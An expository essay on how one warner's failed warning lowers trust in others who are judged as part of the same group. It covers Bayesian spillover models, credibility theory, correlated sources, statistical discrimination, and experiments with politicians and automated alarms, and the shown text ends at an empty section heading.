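# Collective Reputation Among Warners: How One Failed Warning Lowers Trust in Others

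## What a collective reputation is and when a warning counts as failed

A collective reputation is what an audience believes about a group's members in general, based on the group's past conduct. Shoppers have such beliefs about a region's wines, and patients have them about surgeons. People who warn of dangers have collective reputations too. When the public sees several warners as one kind of person, and a danger one of them warned about seems not to have occurred, the public can become less likely to believe the others, including those who had no part in the warning. Since the early 1990s, economists have built formal models of collective reputation, mostly of officials, workers and sellers. The same reasoning is also relevant to storm forecasters, epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and people who warn about artificial intelligence, whose critics often compare them with people who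 raised earlier alarms.

A warner is a person or body that publicly says a harm is coming or possible. Suppose three engineers warn a valley town. Alder says the north dam will give way in the spring flood. Brandt says the gates of the east dam have rusted and will not open in an emergency. Costa says the hillside above the reservoir could slide into the water. The local paper calls all three "the dam doomsayers". In spring the river rises, and the north dam holds. What should the town now think about the gates and the hillside?

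The state of the north dam has no bearing on rust at the east dam. But the townspeople cannot inspect gates or hillsides themselves, so they were relying on the judgment of Brandt and Costa, and they have just learned something about the judgment of a person they took to be similar. How much Alder's error shows about Brandt and Costa depends on how alike the three are. If all three trained in the same office and use the same method, the error is a reason to doubt that method, but it is hardly a reason to doubt the other two if only a headline links them to Alder.

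The three engineers form a class of warners, which is a set of warners whom an audience judges together because they share a label, a topic or a style. A warner's credibility is the probability, in an audience's view, that the warner's next warning is right. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, similarly treat a firm's reputation as the market's belief about the quality of its product. A credibility spillover is a change in trust in one warner caused by another's record, as when the town trusts Brandt less because of Alder.

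The size of the spillover that the facts justify depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in warners' accuracy that lies between classes rather than within them. If it is zero, an audience learns nothing about a warner's accuracy from knowing the class. If it is one, all members of a class are equally accurate, so any member's record is as informative about a warner as the warner's own. The town also has to choose a reference class for Brandt's warning, which is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. It could use everything the doomsayers have ever said or every past report of rusted dam gates, and the two might give very different success rates.

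### Why an audience looks at the group

The economist Jean Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, defined a group's reputation as a reflection of its members' average past behaviour, and argued that it matters only when outsiders see individual records imperfectly. If outsiders saw every member's full past, they would judge each member on that past, and the group's average would add nothing. If they saw none of any individual's past, they could judge members only by the group, and no member would have a personal reason to protect the group's name, because good and bad conduct would bring the same treatment. Collective reputation applies in the wide range of cases between these extremes, where outsiders observe a member's record "only with noise" (Tirole, 1996, the journal version).

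The noise in the model is that an outsider may not find out when a member has cheated, so a clean record can belong to an honest person or an uncaught cheat. Knowing about the group helps the outsider judge which is more likely.

Members whom outsiders cannot identify may still behave well if their group monitors them. In Tirole's example, a car buyer does not know the names of the worker, foreman and engineer who built the car, but the manufacturer does and can fire them. *Sustaining Group Reputation* reports a laboratory experiment on a similar problem, in which people played a trust game with changing partners and knew only which group each partner belonged to. When information about members' transactions circulated, past behaviour, good or bad, tended to persist through the group's reputation.

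Traceability is how well an audience can connect a past warning to the person who made it. The term comes from work on food. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, modelled growers who sell under a regional name, with Washington apples as their case, and assumed no traceability. Shoppers in the model cannot tell one grower's apples from another's. They learn the average quality only after a delay and use it to predict the quality of their next purchase, so all the growers suffer if some sell bad apples.

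Warners usually sign what they write, so anyone can look up what Alder said. Few people do, and those who do may still be unable to mark the warning right or wrong, because the outcome lies decades off or the wording is too loose. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph on how intelligence services foresee attacks, notes that words like "probably" and "might" convey quite different degrees of likelihood even to people who have long discussed the same evidence. Tirole's premise therefore seems to carry over to warners, though for a partly different reason: the outsiders in his model miss some of the misconduct, while the audience of a warning may have read all of it and still not know what sort of record the warner has.

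### Inference, persistence and incentives

People often say that a failed warning "damages the field". This phrase combines three effects that can occur separately and need separate evidence.

One effect is that the audience draws conclusions about one member from another. The morning after the flood, the town trusts Brandt less, even though Brandt has done nothing and may act no differently in future. This only requires a listener to believe that members of the class resemble one another.

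A collective reputation can persist after the people who earned it have left. Suppose that ten years later Alder has retired, and a newly qualified engineer called Dunne reports a crack in the north dam. The town dismisses the report because it thinks it knows what people who warn about dams are like. Tirole showed how newcomers can suffer for their elders' conduct long after the elders have left, partly because outsiders cannot tell who was present at the time.

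Finally, a shared reputation affects what warners do. Before going public, Brandt could spend three more months testing the gates. Brandt alone would do that work, but everyone the paper calls a doomsayer would share the gain in trust. Brandt may therefore publish now and rely on the others to be careful. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit, here a good reputation, without helping to maintain it. Winfree and McCluskey liken a shared reputation to a natural resource that several users hold in common. A grower who sells poor apples at the price earned by earlier, better ones uses up some of that resource.

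*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) models workers and employers, and separates the inference employers make from the incentive it gives workers. When some workers in a group try harder, employers expect more of every worker in it and pay accordingly. This is already a spillover, even before anyone else changes their behaviour. The higher expectations may then give the other workers more reason to try, but that is a further step that needs its own argument. The same distinction applies to warners. If a survey found that readers trusted Brandt less after Alder's mistake, it would be evidence of the inference, but it would not show whether the distrust lasts or whether Brandt becomes careless.

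### How a warning comes to fail

A warning counts as failed when its audience believes it did not come true, whatever the reason. The definition uses the audience's belief because people adjust their trust according to what they think happened. A warning can therefore fail without having been a mistake.

The north dam may have been sound all along, and Alder may have misread the drawings. In that case Alder raised a false alarm, a failed warning whose danger was never real or was far smaller than stated. Or the dam may have been weak, and held because the operator read Alder's report in January, lowered the reservoir and reinforced the wall. That would make it an averted warning, one whose danger was real and was prevented. People who see only that the dam held can't tell the two apart. The preparedness paradox is the tendency to conclude, after good preparation, that there was never much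 to prepare for. Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would malfunction on 1 January 2000, is a disputed example. Telling an averted warning from a false alarm requires evidence beyond the outcome, such as what the repair crew found inside the wall or how a similar dam fared without repairs.

A third possibility is that the warning's date or condition has not arrived. Alder may have said that the dam would fail in a flood above a certain height, and this year's flood may have fallen short of it. An attacker can also postpone. In the early months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Each time, warnings had gone out, some of them from the deputy of Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. Grabo judges that these warnings were valid when issued, but that they led people to disbelieve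 the final one. Neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940. Grabo sees a similar pattern in the Korean War, where the delay before the Chinese counteroffensive encouraged a false confidence that it would never come. On Grabo's account, an intelligence service still cannot hold back a warning on the chance that the enemy will postpone.

Some failed warnings fit none of these descriptions. A warner can give low odds, be right about them, and then see nothing happen. Grabo suggests that the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet if, in early December 1941, it had judged the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor to be even 10%. Of ten warnings that correctly give a 10% chance, nine on average will not come true. An audience that counts those nine as failures will come to distrust a warner who judged the odds correctly.

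### What one failure does to one warner's credibility

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It weights each explanation in proportion to how probable that explanation made the evidence.

Take Alder alone. Suppose the town thinks it equally likely that Alder is a careful warner, whose warnings come true 80% of the time, or a careless one, whose warnings come true 30% of the time. Before the flood, Alder's credibility is the average of the two, 55%. A careful warner fails 20% of the time and a careless one 70%, so after the failure the probability that Alder is careful is

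(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

Alder's credibility is now 0.22 × 80% + 0.78 × 30%, or about 41%. One failure has cost 14 percentage points.

This result depends mostly on the gap between 20% and 70%. If the town knew that operators often act on the warnings of careful engineers, it would expect careful engineers to have more failed warnings, and this one would count for less. Levin makes the same point about doctors. A malpractice suit may severely harm a doctor's name if patients believe that only the least attentive doctors are sued, but the harm may be smaller if they believe that suits are common and not very informative.

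*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* examined the false-alarm ratio in the United States, which is the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. A rise of one standard deviation in that ratio (a fairly ordinary amount of variation) increased expected deaths by between 12% and 29% and expected injuries by between 14% and 32%, presumably because people grow slower to take shelter. Because all the warnings came from the National Weather Service, the result is good evidence that a warner's own failures matter, but it doesn't show that they harm anyone else's credibility.

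### From officials and apples to warnings

Most formal models of collective reputation come from the economics of corruption, product quality and hiring. Their parts have rough counterparts among warners.

| Setting | Member of the group | What counts as quality | What a poor reputation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption (Tirole) | Official or supplier | Not cheating | Less valuable work |
| Product quality (Winfree and McCluskey) | Apple grower | Taste and texture | A lower price |
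| Hiring (Levin) | Worker | High effort | Lower pay |
| Warnings | Warner | Accuracy | Being ignored |

A warner's accuracy is better measured by how reliably they speak up about dangers that are real, and about as large and likely as stated, than by whether their warnings come true. The latter measure would count every averted danger against the person who warned of it, and would favour warners whom nobody heeded. The other parts of the models are easier to apply to warnings. Effort is the work of checking a claim and stating its odds and date, and the gain from cheating is the attention that a more frightening claim would bring.

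The models apply least well to warnings where they assume that the audience eventually learns the quality of what it was given. Economists call an apple an experience good because the buyer discovers its quality by eating it. The audience for a warning may never learn whether it was right, because people acted on it or because the harm is rare or distant. The models should therefore fit storm forecasts, which have short deadlines, much better than warnings about the next century. They also treat poor quality largely as a choice, but a warner can be careful and sincere and still be wrong.

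Warners can also fail by keeping quiet, which has no counterpart in the apple model. A group of warners known for false alarms could improve its reputation by warning less often, but it would then miss real dangers. For tornadoes, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about equal size on casualties. It concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

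## How one warner's failure becomes evidence about the others

Alder's failure is evidence about Brandt only if the two engineers share something that affects how often they are right and the town is unsure how good it is. The failure then makes it more likely that this shared factor is poor, and Brandt's warnings depend on it too.

### A class that is either good or poor

Suppose the town has never seen how a dam doomsayer's warning turned out. It believes that dam doomsayers as a class are either good, each right 60% of the time, or poor, each right 10% of the time, and it considers the two equally likely. Before the flood, it therefore gives any member's warning a 35% chance of being right.

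If every failed warning counts as a mistake, members of a good class fail 40% of the time and members of a poor class 90%. Alder's failure lowers the probability that the class is good to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The east gates have not yet faced an emergency, but the town now expects Brandt to be right about 25% of the time (0.31 × 60% + 0.69 × 10%). If the north dam had given way, the probability of a good class would have risen to 0.86, and Brandt's credibility to about 53%.

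Alder's failure lowers the town's trust in Brandt by 10 percentage points, while a success would have raised it by 18. Failure is weaker evidence because it is common in both kinds of class. A failure is 2.25 times as likely from a poor class as from a good one, but a success is six times as likely from a good class as from a poor one, so one success outweighs two failures. The town also gave failure a 65% chance and success 35%. Under Bayes' rule, the likely small loss must balance the unlikely large gain, because otherwise the town should have started with a different level of trust.

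The asymmetry reverses for a class of warners who are usually right. If a good class were right 90% of the time and a poor one 40%, a failure would lower an untested colleague's credibility from 65% to 47%, while a success would raise it only to 75%. The common view that trust is easier to lose than to gain therefore applies better to warners who are usually right, such as bridge inspectors, than to people who warn of rare disasters.

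Each further failure by another member does less damage than the last. In the original example, a second failure lowers the figure for Brandt from 25% to 18%, and a third lowers it to 14%. However many other members fail, the figure can't fall below 10%, the accuracy of a poor class.

### When members of a class differ

In this example, Alder's own credibility falls as far as Brandt's, to 25%, because the example assumes that every member of the class is equally accurate. In a more general model, each member's accuracy is the sum of a shared class mean and a personal part. The town's uncertainty about the class mean has variance t², the personal parts have variance s², and luck adds noise with variance e² to each outcome.

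When an outcome arrives, the town compares it with what it expected and moves its belief by some fraction of the surprise. The best fraction is the covariance between the outcome and the thing the town wants to estimate, divided by the variance of the outcome. Alder's outcome has variance t² + s² + e². It has both the class mean and Alder's personal part in common with Alder's accuracy, but only the class mean in common with Brandt's. The two fractions are therefore

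for Alder: (t² + s²) ÷ (t² + s² + e²)

for Brandt: t² ÷ (t² + s² + e²).

Dividing the second by the first gives t² ÷ (t² + s²), which is the intraclass correlation. The noise cancels out, so luck affects how much the town learns about anyone from one failure, but the share of Alder's loss that passes to Brandt depends only on how alike members of the class are.

For the class that is either good or poor, s² is zero. If a correct warning scores 1 and a failed one 0, t² is 0.0625 and the variance of an outcome is 0.2275, so the fraction is about 0.27. A failure is 0.35 below the expected score and a success is 0.65 above it. Multiplying these differences by 0.27 gives the same changes as before, about 10 and 18 points.

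The table keeps the total variation in accuracy at 0.0625 and changes only how much of it lies between classes. Everyone starts at 35%.

| Intraclass correlation | Alder, after Alder fails | Brandt, after Alder fails | Brandt, after Alder succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 53% |

A longer record for Alder averages out the luck, but it can't raise the fraction for Brandt above the intraclass correlation. If that correlation is 0.2, a town that knew Alder's accuracy exactly should move its estimate of Brandt by only a fifth of the difference between Alder's accuracy and the accuracy it had expected.

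### When a failure should not spread

If the members of a class have nothing in common beyond a newspaper's label, t² is zero and so is the spillover. The spillover is also zero if the town already knows the class mean. The same case arises in credibility theory, the mathematics insurers use to set a customer's premium partly from that customer's own claims and partly from the average for similar customers. The classical formula gives other customers' claims no weight because it assumes the insurer already knows the average.

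Jewell (1975) reports in *The Use of Collateral Data in Credibility Theory* that many analysts found this disturbing, since a company's other contracts seem to be good evidence about what sort of customers it has. To address this, Jewell assumed that each company's customers come from a wider universe and may be better or worse than the national average. The model has one variance for differences between companies' portfolios, one for differences between customers within a portfolio, and one for luck, which correspond to t², s² and e². As the first variance approaches zero, other customers' claims drop out and the model reduces to the classical formula. As it grows very large, those claims completely replace the national average.

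A town that had tracked dam doomsayers for a century would thus learn almost nothing about Brandt from Alder's failure. It would still judge Brandt partly by the average for the class, as it did before the flood. A warner can therefore be judged as a member of a group without losing trust over another member's mistake. New classes of warners are the most exposed to spillover, because nobody yet knows how reliable they are on average.

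Even very long records from only a few members leave the class mean uncertain, because those members may be unrepresentative. In Jewell's model, the weight on the observed average of r members is at most r·t² ÷ (r·t² + s²), which is 43% for three members and an intraclass correlation of 0.2. In that case, an audience that knew everything about three famous warners should still base more than half of its estimate of the class on its prior expectations.

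Brandt's own record also limits the damage from Alder's failure. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.2 and Brandt has already issued ten warnings, about as many of them correct as the town expected. Alder's failure then lowers trust in Brandt by roughly 0.4 of a percentage point, compared with 1.9 points if Brandt had no record. Brandt's results already reflect the effect of the class mean, so news about the class adds little. But few people who warn about rare or distant dangers have ten outcomes on record, so trust in them depends on the class for much longer than trust in a storm forecaster does.

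### Copied warnings and shared methods

So far each warner's luck has been independent of the others'. But Alder, Brandt and Costa may all have relied on the same survey of the river. If that survey was wrong, the town would see three failures with a single cause.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives an example with financial analysts. Three of them predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three others offer different and detailed arguments for the same prediction, but all of them rely on one credit-rating report. Both groups supply three opinions, and the first supplies far more evidence. If the errors of m reports all correlate with one another by ρ, the reports are worth

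m ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression for experts' forecasts and pointed out that it can never exceed 1/ρ, so that at 0.5 no number of experts is worth more than two. The formula is exact only for normally distributed errors with equal correlations, but the ceiling is a useful guide elsewhere.

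Failures that share a source should be discounted. In the example of the good or poor class, three independent failures lower an untested colleague's credibility to 14%, but three failures copied from one bad survey should lower it only to 25%, because they are in effect one failure. The same discount applies to agreement. Bara considers two reports that each have a 70% chance of being right, on a question that is otherwise even. If the reports agree, the probability that they are right is about 85% when they are independent, but stays at 70% when one is a copy of the other. A critic who lists ten failed warnings that all came from one forecast therefore has about one piece of evidence, as does a defender who cites ten experts relying on that forecast.

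An audience often can't tell whether one of two reports is a copy of the other, because the reports look the same either way. Bara proves that any fixed answer the audience gives must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. In a test with a small language model that read memos about invented companies, Bara used a program to group the model's reports by how similar their text was. Changing the style of the reports changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources changed it by only 0.04.

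The same experiments measured the effect of ignoring dependence. When a program treated 32 readings of one memo as independent, its 95% ranges for the company's revenue contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Assuming independence did no harm when each of 16 reports came from its own memo. Extra reports from a common source can still help, because a second reader can correct the first reader's slips, but no number of readers can correct an error in the memo itself.

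A shared method also has an opposite effect, because it can make Alder's failure stronger evidence about the others. An error in one river survey may not recur, but if every dam doomsayer will use the same faulty formula again next spring, the fault is part of the class mean. The town should count the joint failures as few pieces of evidence, but give each one more weight as a sign of what users of that formula will get wrong next.

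*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) tested whether people reason about a shared background in this way. It used a Bayesian model by philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which one common factor influences the reliability of every source. A hundred participants put the chance of a UK stock market crash at 32% on average and the reliability of economists at 60%. They then read that an economist was completely certain the market would crash within six months. The warning made them think a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first recovered, although the first had said nothing new.

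Participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, and they fell further if the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. All these changes were in the direction the model predicts. The experiment is evidence that people use information about a shared background to judge individual warners. It doesn't show how people respond to a failed warning, because participants never found out whether the market crashed.

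### Partial pooling

Statisticians have long used one group member's results to estimate another's. *Bayesball* (2008), a statistical model of fielding in major league baseball, compares three methods. "No pooling" estimates each player from that player's data alone, "complete pooling" treats all players as one, and "partial pooling" gives each player a separate estimate that also draws on the others. For many players with little data, the estimates without pooling were undefined or clearly unrealistic. Complete pooling also fitted badly, because the players differed. An untested warner is like a player with no data, so an audience that judges the warner at all has to rely on the record of other warners.

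*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes a classic demonstration by the statistician Carl Morris. He collected the records of 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and tried to predict their averages for the rest of it. The obvious prediction for each player is his average so far. James–Stein estimation instead moves every prediction toward the group's average of 0.265, and moves it further when more of the spread between players looks like luck. Here it kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the group's average, and its total squared error was less than a third of that of the obvious predictions.

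Thurman Munson had hit 0.178 so far. The method predicted 0.247, and he went on to hit 0.316. His prediction depended partly on Roberto Clemente, the leading hitter, because Clemente's hits raised the group's average. If Clemente had made 9 hits instead of 18, Munson's prediction would have been about 0.009 lower at the same rate of shrinkage. This spillover occurs even though the two players bat independently, because the method uses the group's average to improve its predictions. It doesn't assume that one player affects the other.

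Efron also describes a drawback, the "Clemente problem". A method with a low total error can still do badly for an unusual member of the group. Clemente hit 0.400 early in the season, the method predicted 0.294 for the rest of it, and he hit 0.346. Baseball fans already knew that he was exceptional, but the method ignored this and gave too much weight to less talented players. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) returns to these data with the aim of pulling such members less strongly toward the group. But Clemente's early average was too high by 0.054 and the pooled prediction was too low by 0.052, so in his case pooling was no worse than ignoring the group. The fans did better because they had seen more of his own record.

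### Statistical discrimination and the careful member's complaint

Economists call partial pooling statistical discrimination when employers use it on job applicants. The employers judge individuals by their group's average because they lack better information, without disliking the group. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 version, an employer combines an applicant's imperfect test score with the group's average, and relies more on the average when the test is less reliable. Kenneth Arrow, and later Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, showed that even when groups have no underlying differences, employers' low expectations of a group can discourage its members from acquiring skills, which makes the expectations come true. Levin connected this mechanism to collective reputation. The inference from Alder to Brandt requires only Phelps's part of the theory.

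A modest shift in a group's reputation can sharply change how others treat its members. Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, describe a test with three possible results. Employers promote anyone with a clear pass and nobody with a clear fail, whatever their group. They promote a worker with an unclear result only if the group's reputation reaches a certain threshold.

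Brandt's photographs of the gates might be unclear in this sense. Suppose photographs like these accompany half of all true warnings and a quarter of all mistaken ones, and that repairing rusted gates gains the town as much as repairing sound ones wastes. Under Kim and Loury's formula, the threshold is then 0.25 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or one third. The town repairs the gates when Brandt's credibility is 35%, but not when Alder's failure has lowered it to 25%. If repairing rusted gates gained ten times what repairing sound ones wasted, the threshold would be about 5%, and the town should repair the gates at either level of credibility. How much a spillover matters therefore depends on the stakes as well as its size.

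Another class of warners might gain from the doomsayers' trouble. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that in Coate and Loury's model, one group's recovery has no effect on any other group. A later model by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman links the groups' wages, and in it the dominant group may benefit when employers discriminate against the other group. Warners who compete for one budget for precautions are closer to Moro and Norman's model.

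The town's trust in Brandt fell on the day the north dam held, however carefully Brandt had checked the gates. Brandt can fairly complain of being blamed for Alder's mistake. The essay *Statistical discrimination is externality deliniation* calls this an externality within the group, a harm that one member's conduct imposes on the rest, and adds that observers choose which groups to notice. The town chose to think in terms of "doomsayers" rather than hydraulic engineers, though nothing about the dams required it to.

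The usual reply is that the town cannot avoid generalising. Even judging Brandt by Brandt's own record means generalising from old warnings to a new one, and an untested warner has no record. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that the moral duty to treat people as individuals does not forbid inductive generalisation. It requires a kind of respect for a morally important property that each person has, which Eidelson explains through the philosophy of autonomy. On this view, the town may lower its estimate of Brandt because of Alder's failure without wronging Brandt.

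That reply defends only a careful inference. It doesn't excuse the town if it chooses a class whose members have little in common, or refuses to look at the gates when a clear photograph would make the class irrelevant. It also holds only if the town is right about the class average. Laouénan and Rathelot (2022) found that Airbnb hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than other hosts for comparable listings in the same neighbourhood. They used the information that accumulates in guests' ratings to estimate that the gap would disappear if guests could see everything about a listing, which points to statistical discrimination. But about three-quarters of the gap came from guests' mistaken beliefs about the average quality of minority hosts' listings.

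## How audiences group warners, and how far distrust has been measured to spread

How much trust the town actually loses in Brandt after Alder's failure is a psychological question, because people group warners by whatever cues are at hand, and those cues may have little to do with accuracy. Most of the measurements below concern automated alarms, software and politicians. The alarm experiments are the closest match, because participants receive warnings, see some fail and decide whether to heed others. The experiments on software and politicians show how people generalise from one member of a group to the rest, but apply to warners only by analogy.

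### What makes separate sources look like one

A single headline grouped Alder, Brandt and Costa together before the townspeople knew anything about them. A label probably has more effect when the people under it already seem alike, and outsiders are quick to see a likeness. People see less variety in groups they don't belong to than in their own, which psychologists call out-group homogeneity.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, measured this perception for algorithms that do government work. They asked 300 online respondents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far certain workers and algorithms belonged to the respondents' own group. The workers averaged 5.3 and the algorithms 1.9. In a later experiment, respondents also rated algorithms that calculate benefits as more alike (5.6) than people who do the same job (4.5). Few townspeople are engineers, so most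 probably see less difference between a specialist in gates and one in hillsides than either specialist would.

Audiences may also group sources that have similar messages or similar jobs. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) presented participants with six human crew members and six automated components, and asked how similar they were and how closely their functions were related. Both ratings predicted how much trust differed between participants who had read about an error and those who had not, but the ratings overlapped too much for the experiment to show which of them mattered. Three engineers who all say that the valley will flood would score high on both, so an audience that relies on similarity may group them even if their evidence is independent.

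People should be less likely to group warners they know individually, and the experiments on automation roughly fit this. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that only three earlier studies ran over several days. Those three are among the few in which distrust stayed with the faulty device. Most of the others gave participants less than an hour with the system. The tasks also differed, so experience may not fully explain the results.

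Looking different does not seem to be enough to stop distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and co-workers in which people identified targets with the help of four drones. The drones looked alike for half the participants and differed in colour, size and wing shape for the other half. Distrust spread in both conditions. Participants probably noticed the differences but still thought of each machine as just another drone. Likewise, Brandt could write more calmly than Alder and still be another dam doomsayer to most of the town.

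### Assimilation and contrast

Alder's failure could lower or raise the town's opinion of Brandt. A bad example can make people think worse of something else, which is called assimilation, or better of it by comparison, which is called contrast.

Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, explain both with their inclusion/exclusion model. To judge anything, a person forms a temporary mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. When a bad example comes to mind, including it in the picture lowers the judgment, while excluding it can lower the standard and so raise the judgment. A wide category such as "politicians" can include the bad example, but another individual politician cannot, so the model predicts that the example will lower judgments of the category (assimilation) and raise judgments of the individual (contrast).

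They tested this on 32 students in Mannheim who had no party preference, using the Barschel scandal, a West German affair somewhat like Watergate. Half the students named politicians involved in the scandal before rating anyone's trustworthiness on an 11-point scale, and the other half named them afterward. Among students who first rated politicians in general, those who had just recalled the scandal gave an average rating of 3.4, compared with 5.0 for the others. Among students who first rated three well-known politicians with no part in the affair, those who had just recalled the scandal gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.9 for the others.

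Each of these averages comes from only eight students. The fall in general trust was statistically significant, while the rise for the three individuals narrowly missed significance (p < .08). The evidence was stronger that the reminder affected the two kinds of judgment differently (p < .008).

Each student then made the other kind of rating, and the first answer influenced the second. Students who recalled the scandal and rated the three individuals first gave politicians in general 5.5, compared with 4.1 from students without the reminder. The same scandal lowered general trust by 1.6 points or raised it by 1.4, depending on which question came first. A pollster in the valley could get results that differ just as much by asking about "people who warn about dams" before or after asking about Brandt.

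Contrast is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account, in which one member's failure can never raise another's credibility. The students may have changed how they used the scale. A student who has a notorious offender in mind as the lowest point might rate an ordinary politician 6 instead of 5 without being any more willing to believe that politician.

The students in both conditions presumably already knew about the scandal, so the reminder changed what they were thinking about more than what they knew. Similarly, a columnist who opens an article about Brandt's gates with the story of Alder's dam may lower readers' trust in dam warners even if they learn nothing new.

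A scandal's effect on other politicians may depend on how well known they are. The three politicians in the study were well known. Bless and Schwarz expected that trust in unknown ones would fall, because people would have to judge them by their opinion of politicians in general, but they did not test this. If they are right, Alder's failure might make an established engineer look better and a newcomer look worse. They also expected that a party's supporters might see its disgraced members as untypical and so not judge the party by them.

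In a later experiment, reported in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues again found that thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in particular ones. Both effects weakened when participants also had other relevant politicians in mind. A single famous failure should therefore lower trust in a class of warners most when it is the only case the audience can recall.

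Outside the laboratory, *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) used survey data from before and just after a major scandal broke in the last phase of an election campaign. The scandal hurt the candidate most among the candidate's own supporters. Supporters who knew a lot about it also came to trust other politicians less, and this could happen even if they did not think poorly of the candidate. Because the whole country was exposed to the scandal, there was no comparison group, and other campaign events may have contributed to these changes. If the same pattern holds for warners, the people most likely to lose faith in Brandt and Costa are those who believed Alder and followed the story closely.

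### When one alarm fails among several

Automation researchers distinguish component-specific trust, in which an operator judges each device on its own performance, from system-wide trust, in which the operator judges several devices together. Under system-wide trust, one faulty device lowers trust in the others.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people performed a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while also watching two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the system's reliability rather than judge each gauge separately.

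With only two aids, the bad one makes up half the system, so treating the whole system as mediocre is only a small mistake. Later experiments therefore added more good aids. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Rice and Geels with four gauges and another by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark with eight. Distrust spread in both experiments.

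*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants monitored eight gauges with the help of eight aids. One aid was right 70% of the time, and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed real failures for others. The experiment measured compliance, which is acting when an aid reports a fault, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work when the aid is silent. Both kinds of error reduced people's use of the seven perfect aids, and false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did.

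The comparison between false alarms and misses is the most relevant result for warners, who can make both errors too. It suggests that a group of warners loses more trust when one member raises a false alarm than when one member misses a danger. The difference may be larger outside the laboratory, where people remember who predicted a disaster that never came but seldom notice which experts failed to warn of a real one.

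The operators probably spread their distrust further than the evidence justified, since seven of the aids had never erred and should have been judged mainly on their own records. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw that gave people feedback on the performance of every component. Participants then trusted the components to different degrees, but even with this feedback, one unreliable component lowered trust in the reliable ones. In a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller, people who judged the aids as a single system performed worse with all of them, including the reliable ones.

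However, a person flying a simulated drone has little attention to spare, and keeping one running estimate is easier than keeping eight. Most people who read warnings in the news also have little attention to give them.

Distrust can also spread when people only read about a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Participants rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. In a second experiment, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full, and rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. Trust fell in the failed device and in the others, even though participants had learned nothing about the others.

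The effects were large. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with one factor after setting aside the other measured effects, was 0.37 for the plane and 0.33 for the car. But these figures include the faulty device, and the size of the drop varied considerably between devices, so they overstate how far distrust spread to the devices that worked.

Some of that distrust was reasonable. An airline whose masks drop by mistake may neglect its maintenance, which would affect the flaps too. The participants also had no track record for any of the devices, like a town hearing from a new class of warners. An operator who has watched seven aids perform perfectly has less reason to distrust them.

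Rice's team also examined which people spread distrust most. Of twelve characteristics, including age, income, education and fear of flying, the analysis kept only how negatively people feel when automated devices fail. This accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the working devices on the plane and 18% in the car. Picking the best of twelve predictors in groups of about 50 to 60 people often produces chance results, but the same predictor emerged both times. Longoni and colleagues similarly found, among 400 respondents, that people who were uneasy about new technology generalised more from an algorithm's failure. People who already dislike a class of warners may be the most likely to hold one member's failure against the rest.

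### Where distrust did not spread

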